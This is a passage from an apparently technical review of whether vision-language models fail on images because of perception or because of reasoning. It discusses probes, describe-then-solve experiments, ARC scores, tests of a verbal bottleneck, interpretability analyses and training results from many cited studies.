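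A model hasn't seen the stones in a picture just because the file contains all the information needed to count them. Probes are better evidence, because they are too simple to do much processing of their own. But a probe learns which combination of features matters from thousands of examples of one question, with the right answers. The backbone has to find the same combination among all the other features it might need, with no such tailored training and perhaps none on that question at all. Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *AVA-Bench* that a VLM can fail a question because its training data didn't match the test, even when its encoder is good enough.

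Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem. The first comes from changing only the backbone. LLaVA-OneVision uses the same encoder design in its small and large versions, but the 72-billion-parameter model named the circled letter 44.7% of the time, while the half-billion-parameter model did so 9.8% of the time. Training may have altered the two encoders differently, but the most likely explanation is that the larger backbone made better use of similar visual tokens. On the crossing lines, though, the largest version scored only 45.8%, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter version.

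The second is to leave the whole model unchanged and make the relevant parts of the image easier to find. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) used attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of the image relevant to the question, then masked other parts. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. A backbone that improves this way must already have been able to use the visual content, which a probe can't establish.

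Lau and colleagues' access account concerns models that can write out an image's content correctly, so it doesn't quite fit these results. BlindTest questions ask only for that content, and the models get it wrong even though their encoders contain the answer. Whether this is a failure of perception depends on whether perception ends at the encoder or includes the backbone's processing of the visual tokens, but that definition matters less for repairing the model than the location of the fault.

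### When the encoder does lose the detail

On some tasks, the problem lies in the encoder. In the photograph experiments, the similarity test matched the same spot in two images 81.9% of the time with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, but 53.2% of the time with CLIP, which many VLMs have used. With SigLIP, another common encoder, the test scored 24.8% on matching functions, no better than guessing. A better backbone may be unable to recover what these encoders leave out. This may also be true of charts with closely spaced values, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the encoder remained a bottleneck even after training.

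An encoder can also lose details that its earlier layers held. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a textured surface. In Qwen2.5-VL, the middle layers of the encoder held more information about geometry than its final output. A simple regression could still recover the slant from the visual tokens that entered the backbone, but the model's own estimates did not follow the slant, so the backbone failed to use the information that remained.

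A failed probe doesn't prove that a detail is missing, because the encoder may store it in a form that a simple classifier or similarity score can't pick up. The backbone can do more processing than either. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found evidence that the backbones of three CLIP-based VLMs can make up for weaknesses in the visual features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise found that some vectors inside the backbone were better than the projector's output for outlining objects and matching points. To show that an encoder has lost a detail, researchers need pairs of images that differ in that detail but produce nearly identical vectors, because then no backbone could reliably tell them apart.

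## Do models do better when they describe the image first?

If a model's internal vectors contain details that its answers don't reflect, asking it to write those details down first might help. In describe-then-solve, the model describes the image in one call, then solves the problem in a second call from that text alone. For the map of four cities, the first call might produce "roads: A–C, B–C, B–D", and the second would look for a route from A to D in that list. The model has to choose what to write when it describes a drawing, whereas it can transcribe rendered text.

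A higher score from the description suggests that the model can extract more from the image than it uses when it answers directly, as the access account predicts. An equal score fits a model that already works from something like a description. But it also fits the perception account, because a model that fails to detect a road will also leave it out of the description. A lower score means that the description left out something the model uses when it answers from the image.

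### Graphs and science figures

Fu and colleagues had models describe the image first on four IsoBench tasks, a method they call IsoScratchPad. Each table cell gives the scores from the image, from the model's own description and from the benchmark's best text version.

| Accuracy (%), image / own description / supplied text | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 36.7 / 52.3 / 56.3 | 13.3 / 19.5 / 19.5 | 12.5 / 22.7 / 73.4 |
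| Connectivity | 75.8 / 82.0 / 95.1 | 50.8 / 51.6 / 75.0 | 53.1 / 63.3 / 94.5 |
| Physics | 74.7 / 84.0 / 86.7 | 61.3 / 76.0 / 69.3 | 70.7 / 78.7 / 89.3 |
| Chemistry | 69.3 / 88.0 / 94.7 | 72.0 / 84.0 / 85.3 | 72.0 / 73.3 / 90.7 |

All 12 scores rose, but two of them by only one question: Gemini's on connectivity and Claude's on chemistry. (The paper says that the method improves science scores by up to 14.4 points, but its own table shows a gain of 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo on chemistry.)

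On maximum flow problems, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude seem to struggle with the same drawings for different reasons. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 points lower from images than from text, and describing the image first recovered about 16 of those points, so it could extract most of what it needed from the drawings. Claude recovered only 10 points of a 61-point gap. It solved 73.4% of these problems from the supplied text, so its own descriptions must often have been wrong or incomplete, which suggests a problem with perception.

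Fu and colleagues found that the models had trouble counting items and comparing numbers in images, and that their descriptions tended to leave out important facts. One physics question is about which of two pairs of magnets has the stronger force between them. The answer depends on the distance between the magnets and on their sizes, but models such as Claude described only the distance.

Gemini got five more of the 75 physics questions right when it worked from its own descriptions than when it worked from a researcher's. The difference may be luck, or Gemini may have started solving the questions while describing them, a problem that had earlier led Fu and colleagues to reject descriptions written by GPT-4. Part of the gain may also come from making the models write more, since they tended to reply briefly to images.

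### Abstract puzzles

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* applies a similar method to puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one example, the position of a yellow cell in a small corner block shows how far to rotate a green shape.

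The researchers used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects make a pink board light up and must judge whether new combinations would light it.

The model described each image separately, so its descriptions could not reveal how two images were related. In the second stage, the researchers gave the model both the descriptions and the original images, so it did not have to rely on text alone.

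| Puzzles solved (%) | Directly | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.00 | 73.00 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.00 | 34.50 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4o's descriptions | 22.00 | 82.50 |

The last row is the best evidence for the perception account. With the same solver, better descriptions of single images raised the score by 48 points, to not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored by itself. So on ACRE, most of the difference between the weak model and the strong one comes from how well they read the pictures. Mini-ARC seems to require more than reading the pictures well, since GPT-4o still failed four out of five puzzles when it had its own descriptions.

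The result is harder to interpret when the same model describes the images and solves the problem. The researchers attribute the whole improvement to perception, because the descriptions don't make the hidden rule any simpler. But GPT-4o used the same vision encoder with and without the description step. When asked for descriptions, it could name objects that it had apparently not taken into account when solving the problem directly, which the access account also predicts. It also described each image in a separate call, with instructions to attend to the kinds of features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Adding those instructions to the direct prompt would show how much of the gain comes from them.

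The researchers also read through the models' written reasoning on 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO, and classified the failures:

| Failures in the sample | Perception, directly | Reasoning, directly | Perception, with descriptions | Reasoning, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5) | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

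Perception accounts for 103 of the 120 direct failures, and the researchers conclude that it is the main obstacle. However, they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misread grid counts as a perception failure even if the model would have missed the rule anyway. The descriptions removed 41 perception failures, but reasoning failures rose from 17 to 34. This suggests that in roughly two in five of the puzzles where the descriptions corrected the perception error, the model failed at reasoning instead. Better perception alone would therefore probably solve fewer than 103 of the puzzles.

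### Do ARC systems receive pictures?

The argument that ARC scores understate models' reasoning depends on the form in which the models receive the tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the tasks in the two main versions of the benchmark are natively lists of integers, which software can also draw as coloured grids. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) prints one of these lists and says that most people probably couldn't solve the puzzle in that form.

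Developers can give a model an ARC grid as numbers, as a picture or as both. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry, which used GPT-4o to write programs and gave it an image and several text versions of every grid. An ARC score therefore doesn't necessarily measure how well a model reasons from images. A model that gets the numbers can't mistake one colour for another, but it still has to work out which cells are above which, much as it does with a chess position in FEN.

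Scores have risen quickly. In December 2025, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later, four teams passed 85% in the annual competition, and the winner reached 91.25%, as the winning team reports in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). These teams built their systems for the competition, so the results are weak evidence of how a general VLM handles pictures.

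ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. Low scores on this benchmark can have causes unrelated to vision. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher once it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history.

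### Descriptions written without seeing the question

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison. It tested Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. Each model answered every question once from the image and once from its own description of the image. The instructions for the description were to cover every object, number, colour and spatial relationship, "for someone who cannot see it", and they did not include the question.

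Models scored almost as well with the descriptions as with the images. Averaged over the benchmarks, scores fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. The line Yang and colleagues fitted to the two sets of scores had a slope above 0.90 and an R² of 0.97.

R² is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. Qwen3-VL-2B scores 86.1% on the school science questions of ScienceQA and 13.5% on the competition mathematics of MATH-Vision. Almost any two sensible ways of taking these tests would give a high score on the first and a low one on the second. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, their typical distance from the fitted line is

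s√(1 − R²).

For Qwen3-VL-2B, s is about 25 points over the seven benchmarks with published scores. If the full set varies as much, the typical distance is 25 × √0.03, or about 4 points. Some benchmarks could therefore gain or lose several points when the model describes the image first, but with 200 questions each, much of that change would be due to chance.

The verbal-bottleneck account predicts small average losses like these, since a model should lose little by writing down content that already has a word-like form. But the losses may be small because the images are easy to describe. The printed examples include a rectangle with its sides marked 3 cm and 2 cm, a table with five pairs of values, and a grid of circles, squares, triangles and diamonds. A model that could reason about shapes without words would also lose nothing by working from a sentence about that rectangle. Distinguishing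 the two explanations requires images that are hard to describe in words.

Some questions may not need the image, and on those the two scores would match regardless of how the model handles images. Testing the model with neither the image nor the description would show how many such questions there are.

Fu and colleagues found gains in all 12 cases, but Yang and colleagues found none, perhaps because they told the models to think in writing before answering, with the image as well as with the description. The models may therefore have described the image in both conditions, and when they answered from the image, they could fit that description to the question. This can't be the full explanation, because Lau and colleagues' models also reasoned in writing about images of mathematics problems and still did better from their transcriptions. Perhaps clean text helped those models, while descriptions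 of ordinary pictures lose about as much in detail as they gain in clarity.

### Extra steps, better describers and hidden solutions

Describing an image first takes more computation. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the model can write up to 1,024 tokens before it starts on the question. Any gain might therefore come from the second pass over the problem rather than from the description. *SPARC* (2026) also uses two steps, but the model first picks out the relevant regions of the image and then answers from them. Testing both methods on the same problems would show whether a description adds anything beyond a second, closer look.

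The describer and the solver may also be different models. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the image and Qwen3-8B, a language model, solves the problem. If the pair beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, it may be because Qwen3-8B is better at reasoning.

Yang and colleagues use such swaps deliberately on the questions a model gets wrong. They first give the model descriptions written by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then have the stronger models answer from the weaker model's own descriptions. On average, better descriptions fixed 43% to 48% of each model's failures, and stronger reasoners fixed 33% to 43%.

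That comparison favours perception. A failure counts as repaired if the model succeeds with either describer's text, alone or next to the image, so the model gets up to four tries. A model that guessed at random each time on four-option questions would repair 68% of its failures in four tries. The stronger reasoners get only two tries, and a success counts only if the same reasoner can also answer from the image. Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of luck by giving each model four rewordings of its own description.

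Many failures also have no single cause. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures, better descriptions repaired 41% of Qwen3-VL-2B's failures and stronger reasoners repaired 64%. At least one of the two changes repaired about 73%, so either change alone could fix about 32%.

Finally, the description can contain part of the solution. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling*, the describer may see the question, and one version also passes the describer's tentative answer to the solver. Hiding the question from the describer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows an economic graph and asks for real GDP where two curves cross. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 500 from the image, then changed to the correct answer, 400, when given GPT-5.6 Luna's description. Any thorough description of that graph would report where the curves cross, and so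 would contain the answer. To measure how much this matters, one could count the descriptions that state the answer and recompute the gains without those questions.

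## Do models turn images into words before they reason?

To test whether models need words to reason about an image, researchers have to use images that are hard to describe, unlike a rectangle with its sides marked. The conclusions they can draw depend on which version of the verbal-bottleneck account they are testing.

The weak version concerns only what a model writes. A chain of thought consists of words, so it can carry only what words can express. For example, nobody can recover a shape's exact outline from "a wavy blob with a bump on the left". This version is nearly true by definition, although the model can still draw on the visual tokens while it writes. It predicts that written steps help more with things that have names, so equal help with nameless things would count against it.

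The strong version holds that image content must take a word-like form in the language backbone before the model can reason with it, even if the model answers immediately. For example, the vectors for a picture of a star would first have to resemble the vector for "star". A model that reliably compared shapes it had no words for would refute this, provided that "word-like" has a fixed meaning. If any internal code that distinguishes two shapes counts as a word, no experiment could refute the claim.

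The rival explanation is a general failure of access, in which the model leaves image content unused whether or not it has a name. The two make different predictions:

| | Strong verbal bottleneck | General failure of access |
|---|---|---|
| Content with a name | The model uses it | The model often fails to use it |
| Content without a name | The model fails to use it | No worse than content with a name |
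| Teaching the model a name | Large improvement | Little improvement |

### The Turing Eye Test

Gao and colleagues defend a form of the strong version. They divide the loss of visual detail into a part that occurs in the vision encoder and a part that occurs in the projector:

total loss ≤ ε(encoder) + ε(projector).

They argue that the second part can't be zero, because the projector maps images that mean the same but differ in geometry to nearly the same vectors. Reasoning in text could not then restore the difference. But they assume that projectors do this, and the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. One of their examples of a detail that is hard to put into words is whether two line segments cross, yet the BlindTest probes could still recover this after the projector.

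The Turing Eye Test is a set of 490 images in four groups. One group hides words in detailed scenes, so that the letters show only from a distance. The other three contain distorted three-dimensional characters, dot patterns like those in colour blindness tests, and Chinese characters fused into one. On the first try, 13 of 15 models solved none of the images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-1.6 solved one each. Even with 32 tries per image, no model solved more than two images in any group.

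These striking scores come from a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Its answers are letters, words and characters, which are easy to put into words. The difficulty comes earlier, in picking them out of the dots or the scenery, and an encoder that failed to do this would produce the same scores.

Gao and colleagues also trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the groups, and the results favour this simpler reading:

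| First-try accuracy (%) | Hidden words | 3D characters | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language backbone only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Projector only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

When the researchers trained only the encoder and left the projector and backbone unchanged, the model still solved about nine in ten images. The original projector could therefore pass on the answer once the encoder had extracted it. Shrinking the hidden-word images, which makes the words easier to see but not easier to say, also raised accuracy.

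Gao and colleagues reply that a better encoder isn't a real solution, since the improvement didn't carry over to held-out tasks in other visual styles. That shows the training was narrow, but it doesn't show that the projector is at fault rather than the encoder.

### Things with and without names

Shahgir and colleagues designed a better test, in which the images differ in whether their contents have names. The model sees a marked item in one picture and has to find its match among four items in another, so guessing gives 25%. They used three kinds of item:

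- Points on photographed objects and animals. Some have ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal. Others don't, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet. There are over 11,000 questions of each kind.
- Drawn shapes. The named ones are ten common shapes, such as a star or a circle, and the nameless ones are squiggles that a program generates by running a smooth curve through random points.
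- Faces. The named ones belong to celebrities whom the model can identify, and the nameless ones to people who don't exist. The same image generator made all the pictures, so its quirks can't explain a difference.

The researchers also ran a similarity test on the backbone's own vectors for the marked item and the four candidates, to check whether they hold enough information for a match. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

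| Accuracy (%) | Immediate answer | With chain of thought | Similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The model does worse on nameless items in every case, but the similarity test does too, so the nameless items are also harder to tell apart. For faces this seems to be the whole story. The model's immediate answers are 18.2 points worse for unknown faces, and the similarity test is 18.7 points worse. (The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers report the backbone layer where the test does best, and the celebrity's name may already have formed there.)

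The shapes are better evidence. On common shapes, the model's answers match the similarity test almost exactly, but on squiggles its best answers fall 29 points short. A general failure of access should have affected the stars and circles too. It apparently did in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, whose best score was 28 points below the similarity test on common shapes and 59 points below it on squiggles. That model's results are therefore consistent with both a general failure of access and a further penalty for shapes without names.

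Two squiggles also look more alike than a star and a circle do, and a model might need a bigger visual difference than the similarity test does. Using squiggles that differ from each other as much as the common shapes do would remove this objection.

The chain-of-thought column supports the weak version. All three Qwen3-VL models lost accuracy on squiggles when they reasoned in writing, and the 8B model lost 19 percentage points. Shahgir and colleagues found that the models described details that weren't there and were then misled by their own descriptions. But both Gemma 3 models gained 2 or 3 percentage points. On the photographs, written reasoning helped with both kinds of point, but usually more with the named ones. For those, the models wrote the name and then looked for the same part in the second picture.

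The same column is hard to reconcile with the strong version. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 57% of the squiggles when it answered at once, more than twice the guessing rate, but only 38% when it wrote descriptions down. If its immediate answers had relied on rough internal descriptions, such as "pointed at the top", writing those descriptions down should have worked about as well. When it answered at once, the model seems to have used something about the outlines that it could not put into words.

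### Teaching names, and doing without them

If the lack of a name causes the failure, teaching models a name should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained two small models to name the squiggles. The training images contained at most two shapes, and training never required the models to match shapes across pictures. The names were ordinary words for objects ("anchor"), people's names ("Mary") or random strings ("5F1FT3").

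| Squiggles matched (%) | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every kind of name helped, and the shapes were the same before and after, so visual similarity can't explain the improvement. Afterwards the models reasoned in writing that the marked shape was a "brick" and option D was too, so the answer was D. A general failure of access explains this result less well than it explains the others.

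Even so, a model must tell squiggles apart to name them, so the training may have improved its use of their outlines as well as giving it labels. Comparing the types of name does little to separate these two effects, since ordinary words worked best for one model and random strings for the other. Teaching a model names for half the squiggles and testing it on the other half would be one way to separate them.

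Another way would be to supply the names in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) suggests this is feasible. It pairs 90 familiar and invented objects with made-up words, and alters their pictures in up to 20 steps. Models could learn the new names from examples in the prompt, though less well when an object contradicted what they already knew. They also applied the names more widely than people did. That could be a problem with squiggles, where a name is useful only if it doesn't also fit the shape next to it.

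Shahgir and colleagues then trained the same two models to match squiggles directly, without names, using only 1,000 pairs of images. On new squiggles of the same complexity, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 28.8% to 98.7%, above its best score with taught names. Both models also improved on mazes, which have straight walls on a grid and were not part of the training. On medium-sized mazes, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma 3 4B from 31.9% to 99.3%. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 63% on the most complex squiggles.

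Storing names for the training shapes would not help a model with a new maze, so the models must have learned some way of comparing outlines. They did so without any change to the architecture. The strong version is therefore wrong about what VLMs can do, though it could still describe what they usually do. Shahgir and colleagues conclude something close to this. They regard reliance on names as a shortcut that models learn in ordinary training, where a name is nearly always enough.

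### Reading words out of visual tokens

Researchers can also look for words inside the model with the logit lens. The model normally computes word probabilities from the backbone's last vector. The logit lens applies the same calculation to vectors from earlier layers to find the word each is closest to producing. It also works on visual tokens, although the model never has to output a word at those positions.

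Shahgir and colleagues applied it to a picture of a star in Gemma 3 12B. Up to about layer 30, the decoded words, such as "and" or "from", were unrelated to the picture. After that they were rough descriptions such as "triangle" and "pointed", and around layer 34 the word was "star". Later layers produced "five", presumably for the star's points. A celebrity's face likewise produced his name and then the name of his band. A token from a squiggle produced "legs".

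To compare many images, they collected the set of words decoded from each item and measured how little two sets overlap:

D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one shape gives "star", "five" and "pointed" and another gives "circle", "round" and "pointed", the sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Common shapes and celebrities had higher average distances than squiggles and unknown faces. After name training, Qwen3-VL-2B's distances for squiggles rose to about the level of common shapes, and the type of name with the highest distance also had the highest accuracy.

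This shows that names form inside the model, but the model may not need them. The measure must partly reflect how different the shapes look, because the difference between common shapes and squiggles appears as early as layer 4, long before the decoded words mean anything in Gemma. The model that learned to match squiggles directly also had lower distances than the model that learned ordinary words, yet it was more accurate, at 98.7% against 86.0%. So more word-like vectors don't always go with better answers.

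### Do images and text use the same parts of the model?

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three models process equivalent problems posed as images and as text. The five tasks were counting objects, simple arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the text version of the counting task, the model gets a list such as "book tree book cup".

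For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and individual neurons that keeps at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when they replace the activity of all the others with activity from a different problem. They divided each circuit into three parts, which process the data (the image or the list), process the question, and produce the answer.

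On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components, after correction for chance. The overlap was about zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer. But different components can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts between the circuits. The question and answer parts still worked after a swap, but swapping the data parts was as bad as inserting random components.

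This suggests that the later stages work much the same way for both formats, and that the difference arises while the model processes the data. It doesn't show that the difference is a matter of words. Every task here involves things that are easy to name, so if the strong version were right, the gap between text and images should have been much smaller. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, named the right colour in 76.1% of the text problems and 46.0% of the image problems. The tasks also take very little reasoning, so they provide only limited evidence about the access account.

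### Moving late vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also compared the vectors for each image with those for its text version, layer by layer, and found that they became more similar in later layers. But by then the model had already passed much of the information on to the tokens of the question. The researchers guessed that the image vectors become text-like too late to be useful, and tested this with a form of activation patching. They ran an image through the model once, saved the visual tokens' vectors from a late layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. For counting in Gemma 3 12B, moving the vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

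Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap. Much of that average comes from Pixtral-12B, which gained 17.8 points on judging moods. The other 14 gains average about 3.7 points. The researchers also tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best one for each task, which tends to exaggerate gains.

The vectors from the late layer are more like text, but the model has also processed them for longer. To separate these two effects, Nikankin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text problems, where only the amount of processing changes. Text problems gained less than image problems in about 79% of the comparisons. This result would be more convincing if text had had as much room to improve. Qwen2-VL-7B already solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems and 97.4% of the mood problems as text, so extra processing could have added only a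 few points.

The improvement could reflect a verbal bottleneck, in which the model can't use visual content until it becomes word-like, or a general failure of access, in which the content reaches the question too late. The timing is some evidence against the strong version of the verbal bottleneck. Qwen2-VL-7B counted correctly in 70.9% of the images without patching, although much of the information had left the visual tokens before they closely resembled text. Either a weak resemblance is enough or the model can use content that isn't word-like.

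### When the picture consists of words

Rendered text is the most useful case for separating the two explanations, because everything in the picture is already a word. The models that Lau and colleagues tested did worse from the image than from their own transcriptions of it. If models failed only on content without names, they should solve a rendered problem as well as a typed one. The strong version could still account for this result, since a visual token may hold half a word or a bit of a formula, and a model may not finish converting these pieces before it starts solving the problem. But that is hard to distinguish from careless reading, and it doesn't depend on whether a name exists.

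Lau and colleagues looked inside the models for signs that images fail to trigger reasoning. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same text problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and recorded the vectors at the last token of the prompt in every layer. The main directions in which the two sets of vectors differ form what they call the reasoning subspace. For a vector h from an image problem, they then measured the share of its length that lies in that subspace:

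RSA(h) = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖,

where P keeps only the part of h inside the subspace. A value of 1 would mean that the vector lies entirely within it.

The original model averaged 0.315 on rendered mathematics problems, and 0.377 after reinforcement learning on images of problems that it had solved only as text. Correct answers were also more common on problems with higher values, with correlations of about 0.37 to 0.43.

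Those figures are for images only, so they don't show that the original model's value is lower for an image than for the same problem as text, as the access account requires. The subspace may also just reflect a readiness to write a long answer, because the two instructions change that most directly. Lau and colleagues say that their procedure doesn't identify the causes of reasoning.

Their patching experiment provides stronger evidence. They put the trained model's visual vectors into the original model without changing its weights. The original model's accuracy on the images rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, close to its 75.5% on the typed problems. Only the visual vectors had changed, so the original backbone could already reason almost as well from suitable visual vectors as from text.

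It is less clear what made the new vectors suitable. They might trigger reasoning better, as Lau and colleagues believe, or be more word-like, or record a minus sign that the old ones had encoded less clearly. Applying the logit lens to both sets would test the second possibility. A probe could test the third by measuring how accurately each set records the characters while the model is solving the problem.

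### Reasoning with pictures instead of words

If words are the bottleneck, one remedy is latent visual reasoning, which lets the model take some intermediate steps in another form. At some point in its reply, the model stops producing words and feeds its own internal vectors back in as input, usually for 6 to 12 steps, before it returns to text. The model is trained to make these vectors, called latent tokens, resemble the encoding of a helpful picture, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the image.

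Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such systems, including one of their own. They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, with random noise or with the encoding of part of an unrelated image, or left them out. For every system and both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within 2 points of normal. Some changes lowered accuracy substantially. On a third benchmark, one version of a system called Monet fell from 76% to 41% with zeros, but it scored 78% with no latent tokens. The zeros themselves evidently caused the drop, since the model did not need the tokens they replaced.

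Supplying the encoding of the correct close-up hardly helped either. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data. A close-up contains nothing that isn't already in the full image, so nothing in training required the models to use it. When the researchers hid the relevant region of the main image and trained a model again, it scored 75% with the correct latent tokens and about 60% with useless ones.

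They also made a puzzle with shapes like Tetris pieces. The model sees one piece before and after a rotation and must choose the picture that shows another piece after the same rotation. The helper picture demonstrates the rotation.

| Source of the latent tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The correct helper picture | 86 |
| The model itself | 33 |
| A helper picture from another puzzle | 30 |
| Random noise | 26 |
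| Guessing | 25 |

The model could use a picture as an intermediate step but could not produce one. Its own latent tokens were nearly identical across puzzles, with an average similarity of 0.98.

The general failure of these systems shouldn't count as evidence that models can think only in words, because their training never required them to think any other way. The 86% isn't good evidence against the strong version either, because "a quarter turn clockwise" is easy to say, and the helper picture may have given the model no more information than that. A better test would be the same puzzle with squiggles that bend or stretch in ways that have no name.

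*A failure of Imagination* looks at the reverse problem, in which a model would benefit from turning text into a picture. The model has to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the finished image or a short program that draws the shapes line by line, in shuffled order. The task is fairly easy for Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral when they are given the image, but they do far worse with the program, and no better than the text-only models they were built from. Probes also found no more information about the shapes in the VLMs' vectors for the program than in the text-only models' vectors.

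The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL so that, when it was given the program, its vectors at the start of the reply matched those it would have had for the drawing. This training included no questions about shapes or counts of them, but it improved the model's counting from the program, even for drawings with more shapes than it had trained on. The vectors from the drawing must therefore contain something useful that the vectors from the program lack. This could be the layout of the lines, or something easily put into words, such as "two rectangles and a trapezium".

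## Can training close the gap, and what does that show about its cause?

Training can greatly raise a model's score on images without changing its vision encoder. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, such training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K word problems shown as images from 30.71% to 92.72%. This gain is consistent with the idea that the model could already read the problems and only needed to learn to reason about them, but doesn't prove it.

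### Learning from its own text solutions

The method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output:

1. The model solves a set of training problems as text.
2. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. They draw each of those problems as an image and pair it with the model's text solution.
4. They train the model to write that solution when it gets the image.

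For a problem like Marissa's walk, the model would learn to write out the steps that lead to 6 instead of just replying "12". The researchers also varied which parts of the model they trained:

| GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 93.56 | 30.71 |
| Language backbone only | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Vision encoder only | 93.25 | 85.29 |
| Both | 93.30 | 92.57 |
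| Both, with wrong solutions left in | 93.71 | 91.28 |

A frozen encoder produces the same vectors for an image before and after training. Since the trained backbone solves 92.72% of the problems from those vectors, the vectors must have contained nearly all the necessary words and numbers. The model's transcriptions had already suggested this.

However, this inference applies only to clearly printed words. The encoder may not capture which nodes an edge joins or how high a note sits on the staff. On the Turing Eye Test, the same comparison gave the opposite result, with large gains from training the encoder and almost none from training the backbone.

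Training only the encoder, with the backbone frozen, also recovered 55 of the 62 points that backbone training did. If the gains from training the backbone alone showed that the backbone was at fault, these gains would equally show that the encoder was. Training a component can evidently improve results even if that component didn't cause the gap. For example, the retrained encoder may produce vectors that act like an instruction to show the steps, without representing the words any more clearly.

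The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks for the researchers' conclusion that the structure of the solutions matters more than their correctness. The model solves about 94% of these problems as text, so probably only about one solution in 16 was wrong.

Some of the gains on other benchmarks can't come from better use of images. After training on GSM8K images, InternVL3-8B rose from 33.93% to 68.00% on MMLU images, but it also rose from 59.83% to 75.16% on MMLU text. Training on grade-school arithmetic wouldn't teach a model the law or medicine that MMLU tests. More likely, the model had been answering too briefly or in the wrong format, and training changed this for both kinds of input.

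Training can also close a gap by lowering the text score. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, its MMLU gap shrank from 7.43 points to 0.47, but its image score rose only from 71.01% to 71.73%. Its text score must therefore have fallen by at least 6 points, although the paper says that all models maintained or improved their performance on text.

### Training on problems that fail only as images

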